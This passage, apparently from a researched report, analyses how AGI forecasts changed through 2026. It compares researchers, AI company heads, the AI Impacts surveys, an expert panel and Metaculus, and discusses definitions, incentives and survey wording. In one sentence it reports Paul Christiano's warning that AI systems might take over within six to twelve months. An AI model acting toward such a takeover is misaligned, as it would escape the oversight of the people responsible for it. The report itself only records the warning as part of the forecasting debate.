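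Part of the recent acceleration may have occurred because progress became easier, for example through new training methods, and this would strengthen the third link. So a reader who doubts METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration needs another explanation for it, and should then have more confidence in the third link. In the revised version of 18 November, Davidson adds that he is taking METR's report at face value throughout this argument. Like Erdil, he is uncertain about an explosion driven by software alone.

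### Others who moved in November

Patel made one of the largest revisions. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In mid-November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the fall of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves things well but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but says it matters less for AI research, because AI companies want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why, while mathematicians want understanding and value many problems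 mainly for the theories they lead to. Persistence and wide knowledge of neighboring fields may therefore be enough to find a great many improvements in AI.

He gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example. Researchers had already worked on its central idea before the famous 2017 paper, and a friend of Patel's at an AI company thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. The transformer is a good example of a discovery that patient recombination might have produced. It is weaker evidence about speed, because testing a new design takes computing power as well as an idea, and checking a mathematical proof takes far less computing power.

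Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February. His revision isn't independent of the others, because Larsen, of AI Futures Project, worked with him on significant parts of the essay, and METR's report is the first evidence he offers.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most alarming date, though it was for an AI takeover rather than AGI. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said that very rapid progress was likely soon, that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause. A warning that something could happen within a year is not a median forecast of one year. Still, it is a big change from the 2023 discussion, in which Cotra described Christiano as someone who thought things were "just hard and annoying", with dates perhaps a little later than hers.

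In the spring, Todd expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two years if progress was accelerating. He thought then that the most likely explanations for Mythos's strong results were chance and an unusually large training run. By November he was extrapolating Anthropic's figures on its own research. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of the year. This forecast covers one company's research and is consistent with the faster of his two spring timelines.

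Greenblatt's revision is visible mainly in how far progress had exceeded his forecast. He had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, Mowshowitz says, while METR's figures imply about 1.7 from AI alone. Todd reported in the spring that Greenblatt put the true productivity gain from Mythos at a factor of about 1.6, when Anthropic's staff were saying four. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would raise the overall pace of progress by only 20%. Greenblatt then helped Cotra with the modeling for her post.

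Wildeford, like Mowshowitz, argued that the acceleration is visible only if one includes unreleased models. If he is right, people who forecast from public models will tend to notice such changes late.

### Skeptics who stayed where they were

The people who didn't change their forecasts were often forecasting something else. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep running and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Such systems would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so much of the argument is about robots and the practical knowledge that skilled workers never write down. METR's report covers neither, so it gave Lee no reason to change his forecast.

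The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, another skeptic, told Cotra that it would be strong evidence against his view if AI companies began to trust AI systems with a broad range of decisions, such as leading teams, handling purchases and moving large amounts of money. The test is demanding but fair, because employers find out quickly when they have trusted a bad manager. It also differs from METR's measure, which can rise while people still make all the important decisions.

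Some readers didn't recognize the world Patel described. One, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like it, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with part of the complaint. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job, and he still thinks it is wrong to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. But his forecast requires AI to be excellent at AI research first, and the skeptics' everyday experience is much weaker evidence about that research than about office work, where it is good evidence.

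### How well the chart represents them

The table gives the seven researchers' forecasts with the milestone each time.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median 2052 |
| | 2022 | Transformative AI | Median 2040 |
| | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs | Median about 2036 |
| | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
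| Greenblatt | 2026 | AI's effect on the pace of AI progress during the year | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI or beyond | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like AGI and an intelligence explosion | 3 to 4 years on trend, 1 to 2 if accelerating |
| | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
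| Wildeford | During 2025 | AGI, as the chart defines it | Moved later |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | Complete substitute for remote workers | Somewhat before 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs | Median about 2063 |
| | April 2025 | Complete substitute for remote workers | About 2045 |
| | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

FutureSearch doesn't say which forecasters' definitions it had to stretch, but Cotra's and Erdil's answers from 2023 would both need it. They were asked about 99% of remote jobs, while the chart's definition requires only "most" cognitive work, so they would presumably have given earlier dates for the chart's threshold. The chart also requires AI to be faster and cheaper than people, which their question did not, and that would make their dates later. For Erdil, the first difference probably matters more, because he expected AI to have a big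 effect on the economy while some stubborn weaknesses remained. Someone with that view could expect AI to do most cognitive work many years before it could do 99% of remote jobs.

Bengio's 2023 range runs from 2028 to 2043, so he gave only a few percent probability to an earlier date. If AI as capable as Patel describes arrives in 2027, it will come before that range.

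## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

The chart includes the heads of two leading AI companies, Amodei and Hassabis. Both have talked about dates for years, mostly in interviews, usually for something more demanding than AGI as the chart defines it.

### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The chart's AGI only has to do most cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of that work doesn't require the ability of a Nobel Prize winner, so Amodei's date for powerful AI is probably later than his date for the chart's AGI would be.

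His record on this milestone starts with that essay, because his 2023 remark about a model that could pass for an educated person in conversation described a much less capable system. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He sounded more confident in 2025. At Davos that January, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, he expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. In February he wrote that powerful AI would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. In March Anthropic told the White House to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027.

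A year later he gave slightly later dates. According to Semafor's summary, he wrote in a January 2026 essay that such AI could be two years away, in early 2028. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* that he also wrote that a country of geniuses might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. In February he told Patel that he was 90% sure such AI would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three.

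FutureSearch's claim that Amodei's forecast moved later during 2025 therefore looks right. The middle of his forecast moved by a year or two. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the late end moved by more than five years, from 2030 to early 2036. But he doesn't seem to have thought he had changed his mind. When the editor of The Economist asked him at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he replied that he didn't think the forecast would be far off. Someone who heard "two to three years" in January 2025 and "two years" in January 2026 might even think his forecast had moved earlier, although the second implies January 2028, the late end of the first range.

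Amodei's latest dated forecast appears to be the February interview, well before METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Dario Amodei on the 'Country of Geniuses'* (2026) quotes his surprise that the public doesn't recognize "how close we are to the end of the exponential." He meant that AI had nearly reached the level of his geniuses, not that progress would stop.

### Hassabis and the full range of human abilities

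Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Kanchwala, he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Few jobs require anything like that, so his definition is also much harder to meet than the chart's.

| When | What Hassabis said | Dates this implies |
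|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | Median about 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

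TIME reported the 2025 range and called it "rather pessimistic" by the industry's standards. Hassabis gave the same range in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. The April, June and October figures come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

The number of years he forecast until AGI kept shrinking, but his central date barely moved between January and June 2026, and much of the change came from the passage of time. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved more than a year earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal.

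According to 澎湃新闻, he based the change partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. In February the company reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier protein model, on the hardest combinations of proteins and drug molecules. The company plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. This progress is impressive but weak evidence about AGI, because a system built for one branch of chemistry can improve greatly without becoming more general.

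Some readers of his interviews also find the dates hard to square with his own list of unsolved research problems. They suggest forecasting each missing ability separately, such as continual learning, long-term planning and generating creative ideas. If AGI needs five such advances, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting all five in that time is only 33%. The advances are probably not independent, since AI that speeds up AI research would help with all of them, but a forecast of two to three years relies on that being true.

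Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, during a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He said that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on it, according to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026).

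### Legg's steadier forecast

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others, has the longest forecasting record of the group but is not on the chart. According to Aigazine, in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded, he published a curve that peaked in the mid-2020s and passed 50% in the late 2020s. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he repeated this forecast to Patel in 2023.

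By the end of 2025, Shane Legg was distinguishing "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

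Repeating a forecast like this one as its deadline approaches can mean that the forecaster has become more confident. Suppose Legg's 50% in 2025 covered the next two years, with 25% in each. If the first year passed without AGI and without any surprises, the chance for the second would be 33%, which is 25 divided by the remaining 75. If Legg still gave 50% at that point, he would be more confident than his earlier forecast implied.

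Legg gives an earlier date than Hassabis, but for minimal AGI, while Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and Legg still expects full AGI three to six years later, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after Hassabis's latest range.

Legg would have been a good addition to the chart. He gives a probability, a date and a definition, and his line would have stayed almost flat from 2011 to 2025, while most of the others moved by years.

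### Altman, Huang and AGI that has already arrived

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and five thousand is mid-2038. TIME reported in 2025 that he expected AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said in a July 2026 podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold.

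He then seemed to value the term less. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" a few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, though the blog appears to be machine-written, so the wording may not be reliable. At the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

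Whether Brockman was right depends on which of OpenAI's definitions of AGI one uses. Constantin gives one as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and a model that knows more than any one person might qualify. The definition in the company's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It is hard to see how OpenAI's agents could meet that definition, since in October they still failed at more than half of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

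Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had gone further in March 2026, saying that AGI had already been achieved. He was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked how long it would take for AI to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. But Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and he gave AI agents no chance of building another Nvidia. He had in mind something like a briefly popular app, which would fit the wording of the question but is a long way from automating most cognitive work. Plotting his answer literally would put his date for AGI years before Amodei's, though nothing he said implies that he expects faster progress.

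Researchers disagree just as widely about whether AGI already exists. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even when barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term, used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. So people who have seen the same models can date AGI to several years ago, to September 2026 or to some time in the future.

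### Turning interviews into points on a chart

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a range like "two to three years" has no agreed meaning. If Hassabis meant it as an 80% interval, he gives about a 10% chance that AGI will arrive after October 2029, or about 25% if he meant a 50% interval. He may also have meant only that his best guess lies within that range.

His earlier statements show that guessing probabilities from a range of years can go badly wrong. If the "five to ten years" he gave in 2025 is treated as an 80% interval, it leaves only a 10% chance of AGI by about 2030. But at Davos in January 2026, he stood by his estimate from the year before of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Placing his icon at the middle of the range would have put it in 2032 or 2033, more than two years too late.

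In *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), Amodei describes a smooth rise in cognitive ability, which doubles every 4 to 12 months depending on the measure, and rejects the idea of AGI as a single moment. If he is right, forecasters who agree about the rate of progress could still give dates 4 to 12 months apart because one defines AGI as requiring twice as much ability as the other does. That difference is at least as large as many of the revisions on the chart.

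These problems make Schwarz's preference for less famous forecasters reasonable. He also argues that they have the best track records, but this reason is weaker for recent years. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

People who run AI companies gain from forecasting that AGI will arrive soon, because an investor who expects AGI in 2028 will pay more for a share of the company that might build it than one who expects it in 2050. Hanna and Bender argue more broadly that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of those who claim to be building it, and that the promise of abundance helps technology executives obtain billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

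80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts that the heads of AI companies want to promote their work and raise funds, and that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to end up running such companies. But it argues that nobody has a better view of the next generation of systems. Company heads learn about internal results before outsiders who forecast from released models. For example, Altman's interview in Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, covers OpenAI's internal experiments on mathematical problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, the equations of fluid flow.

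If inside knowledge explains the company heads' early dates, outsiders who get access should move their forecasts earlier. METR's assessment is close to a test of this. Its staff worked inside Anthropic and found faster progress than the AI Futures Model had predicted. This supports the companies' views on the speed of AI research, but is weaker evidence for their AGI dates.

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, where he presumably sees more than the public does, but his median of 2040 is still more than ten years later than Hassabis's range. The two men are forecasting somewhat different things, but working inside the company evidently doesn't lead everyone to expect a date in the 2020s.

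Heads of AI companies may forecast early dates for AGI simply because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. If incentives were the main explanation, early forecasts should be rarer among people who don't profit from them. But after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo kept forecasting AGI about as early as Altman did, and Legg had no company to promote when he made his 2009 curve.

FutureSearch's compilation reports Altman's account of early 2025, when OpenAI worried that its revenue wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying. It expanded into consumer apps and media as a hedge. Altman was predicting AGI within four years at the time, so the hedge suggests less confidence in private than in public, although a company can be sure of the technology and still doubt that customers will pay in time. Altman now says the hedge looks absurd, because revenue across the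 industry grew faster than anyone had expected.

Forecasts that companies made privately and published later would be better evidence. If each lab gave an outside body its dated predictions for unreleased models, along with the internal results behind them, anyone could later check whether its leaders had said the same things in public. Comparing those predictions with outsiders' forecasts would also show whether and how much inside information improved accuracy.

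## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Everyone on Schwarz's chart chose to publish a forecast, and the company heads among them profit when people believe in early dates. Surveys and panels reach many people who would never have published a date, and these people tend to expect AGI much later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033. Answers from an expert panel that April and May imply a median of about 2057.

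### What AI researchers answered

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), her team looked for everyone who had published the year before in six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and offered each participant $50. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

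The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. They also had to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them for it.

In 2016, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, by about 2061. The 738 researchers surveyed in 2022 gave nearly the same date, 2060, but in the 2023 survey it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also reports a 10% chance by 2027.

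OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 80,000 Hours takes the jump as a sign that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as everyone else. That probably explains most of the jump, but Grace's team had also gone from two venues to six, so many of the 2023 respondents came from groups that she hadn't surveyed before. The forecast dates for most of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys also moved earlier, so the shift wasn't limited to one question, although the wider pool could have affected all of them.

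Comparing polls of different groups can be misleading. An older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a median 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and 90% by 2075. Grace's 2016 survey asked different people a differently worded question, so comparing the two results could wrongly suggest that experts' forecasts had moved more than ten years later.

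The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers that got 4%. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Most of Grace's other checks concern the answers about human extinction, and are weaker evidence about dates.

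The age of the data is a bigger problem. In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", and 80,000 Hours' review, which includes other forecasts from February 2026, still relies on the 2023 figures. The researchers surveyed in 2023 answered before most of the progress that changed the forecasts on the chart. There are signs that their views have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. But the questions differed, and neither asked for a date.

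### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked some respondents, chosen at random, about "full automation of labor" instead. This is the point when, for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for machines doing every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the 2022 survey, the date for full automation of labor was 2164.

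80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep even if machines were better at everything, or may not have thought carefully about the question. Another result in the same review supports the second explanation. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but a 30% chance that it could do every task, including AI research, by then.

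The survey also varied whether respondents had to supply the year or the probability. Half of them gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave the chance of the milestone within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers from before anyone had combined or smoothed them:

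| Milestone | Respondents who supplied the year | Respondents who supplied the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% within 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

For the "every task" milestone, the date with even odds was 2043 among respondents asked for a year and 2063 among those asked for a probability. The two groups were random halves of the same sample and used the same definition. The well-known 2047 estimate combines both groups' answers.

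To merge the forecasts, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would not work, because a few enormous answers can distort the mean. When respondents gave the year by which all occupations had a 50% chance of being automatable, the mean answer was 784,000 years away and the median was 70.

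An average of probabilities can match almost nobody's view. Suppose half of the researchers give an event a 2% chance by 2100 and half give it 98%. The average is 50%, though no one thinks the odds are even. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in forecasts for the automation of all occupations. For both 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of researchers gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%. The 2116 date is therefore best read as the result of a split between two groups.

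Adamczewski would combine the tasks and occupations questions and use the median researcher's probability for each year instead of the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, but is much more confident that reports of the survey should show how widely researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of researchers gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Reporting that "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" omits both that spread and the 2116 figure, which Adamczewski finds has had far less coverage.

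### A panel of experts in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It sends them a new survey every month, and members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters keep performing well on geopolitical questions for several years.

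Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
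- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. To include it, one multiplies each conditional probability by 0.8:

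| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 divided by 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057. The superforecasters' overall median would be about 2054 if their answers had the same spread. Both dates are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions and assume that probability rises evenly between the dates given, but they are the figures to compare with an ordinary median such as Kokotajlo's.

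The panel's date is also a forecast of when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which may be some time after it does. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel would argue about it for five years should answer 2040. Such arguments are likely, because well-informed people who have used the same models already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The panel could also agree too early, and nobody knows who will be on it in 2050. The institute needs some way to decide whether the forecasts came true, and a vote is reasonable, but it means that members are partly predicting one another's votes.

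The institute also asked the experts how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, which could explain some of the difference. Many of the experts may also think that AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition in every occupation.

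The institute had asked only the impact question before, in the summer of 2025. It compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times, which avoids the problem of changing membership that led Schwarz to follow individuals. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from the level of credit cards to that of electricity.

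These changes are small given how much AI improved over the nine months. About 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Everyone on the chart who revised in early 2026 moved in the same direction, whereas more than two in five of the panel's large revisions went the other way. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the panel was asked about AI's impact by 2040 and not for an AGI date. Still, the panel is better evidence of informed opinion as a whole, and it suggests that opinion shifted less sharply than the chart implies.

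### Metaculus

Metaculus, whose users supply one of the chart's fifteen entries, has the longest continuous record of any crowd. Its main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has been open since August 2020, when the median was about 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast later moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The table follows the forecast from there, using saved copies of Metaculus pages. Each range in the table covers the middle 50% of the forecast probability, so it is narrower than the chart's 80% intervals.

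| When | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Starts in 2029 |
| By June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median moved three years later in the year to February 2026, and has since moved more than two years earlier. Schwarz found the same pattern among individuals, but the median followed it with a delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the first months of 2026, while the Metaculus median moved only two months and had its large revision afterwards. The latest figure, which Metaculus shows with about 1,900 forecasters, is older than METR's November report on Anthropic, so today's median may well be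 earlier than November 2030.

The crowd has also grown by about a third since December 2024, when it had 1,437 members, so new members could account for part of each shift in its forecast.

To count as general AI on Metaculus, a single system has to meet four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the wording. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine in a conversation that can include images and audio;
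- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems like those in job interviews, at the first attempt.

*Montezuma's Revenge*, the video game that Schwarz mentioned on Hacker News, is not among them. It belongs to a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. He may have had that question in mind for the chart. The choice would matter because, in the copies from the first half of 2026, the weaker milestone had a median of June 2028, more than four and a half years before the stronger one. By autumn the gap had narrowed to about three years.

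80,000 Hours points out that the definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The robot requirement could delay the date for years after AI can do office work, because robotics has lagged behind. But none of the four conditions requires a system to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It is therefore unclear whether the Metaculus date should be earlier or later than a date for the chart's AGI.

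### Why the dates differ from the chart's

These groups might give later dates because they consist of different people, forecast harder milestones, answer differently worded questions, or disagree about AI itself. A few comparisons hold some of these factors constant.

| Comparison | What differs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023, every occupation and every task | Wording | 69 years |
| Researchers in 2023, supplying the probability and supplying the year | Wording | 20 years |
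| Metaculus in autumn 2026, general and "weakly general" AI | Definition | About 3 years |
| Researchers and an AI-focused group, every task | Membership, and about a year | 13 to 17 years |
| The panel's experts and its superforecasters | Membership | 3 years |

The effect of wording is the best established, because AI Impacts assigned its questions to respondents at random. The effect is large enough to produce the gap between the panel and the chart, but nobody has tested the panel's wording against the chart's, so the gap may have another cause.

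Forecasts also depend heavily on who is surveyed. The AI-focused group is the 421 people in the survey where Cotra came third. Epoch AI reports that they answered a question about high-level machine intelligence with the same definition as Grace's. Half of them expected it by 2030, compared with 2047 in Grace's combined result, or 2043 among the researchers who supplied a year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, but usually no more than five years. They also answered about a year after the researchers Grace surveyed, and the jump between her 2022 and 2023 surveys shows that a year can make a large difference. But timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

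There is a similar contrast between superforecasters and Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about 28% by 2030. 80,000 Hours says that both used the Metaculus definition. ChatGPT's release again came between the two forecasts, but Samotsvety's forecast had also moved earlier since 2022, so the two groups may have been closer that year. Samotsvety is also not independent of the chart, because Lifland is one of the group's leaders.

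The panel's harder definition probably explains part of the gap. FutureSearch asks when AI can do "most" cognitive labor, while the panel's AGI must excel in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the panel's milestone for years without affecting FutureSearch's. The panel's cost limit makes its milestone easier to reach, because its AGI may cost five times as much as a person, while FutureSearch's must be cheaper than one.

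But definitions can't be the whole explanation. The panel's milestone is easier in most respects than the one in Grace's survey, which covers every task, apparently including physical ones. If only definitions mattered, the panel should have given a date earlier than 2047, especially after two and a half more years of rapid progress, but it gave a later one. Either its members are more skeptical than Grace's researchers or the requirement for agreement adds many years, and probably both are true to some extent.

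Interviews provide direct evidence that researchers disagree about the technology itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All of them accepted that AI might one day improve itself repeatedly, but those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This is close to the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and changing definitions would not remove it. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate how many years this skepticism adds to a typical academic's forecast.

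These comparisons cannot establish why people who follow AI closely expect AGI sooner. They may know more, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to take up the subject. Their better record on recent progress slightly favors the first explanation. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated that progress the most and AI experts less. Before the panel had finished answering, the best model's time horizon had already come close to the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026. But forecasters could be right about next year's models and still be wrong about the last few occupations, on which the panel's date depends.

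Comparing the panel's forecasts with those of November 2026 overstates the gap, because the panel had answered about six months earlier. The gap between the panel's overall median and Lifland's AGI median from April 2026 is about 24 years.

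## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Most of the AGI dates on Schwarz's chart are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Even a date that has passed reveals little about one forecaster's skill. Someone whose median is 2030 may still have judged well if AGI comes in 2034, since half of all well-judged medians should turn out too early. So people check forecasters on questions with earlier answers, such as how AI will score on a test next year or how much AI companies will earn.

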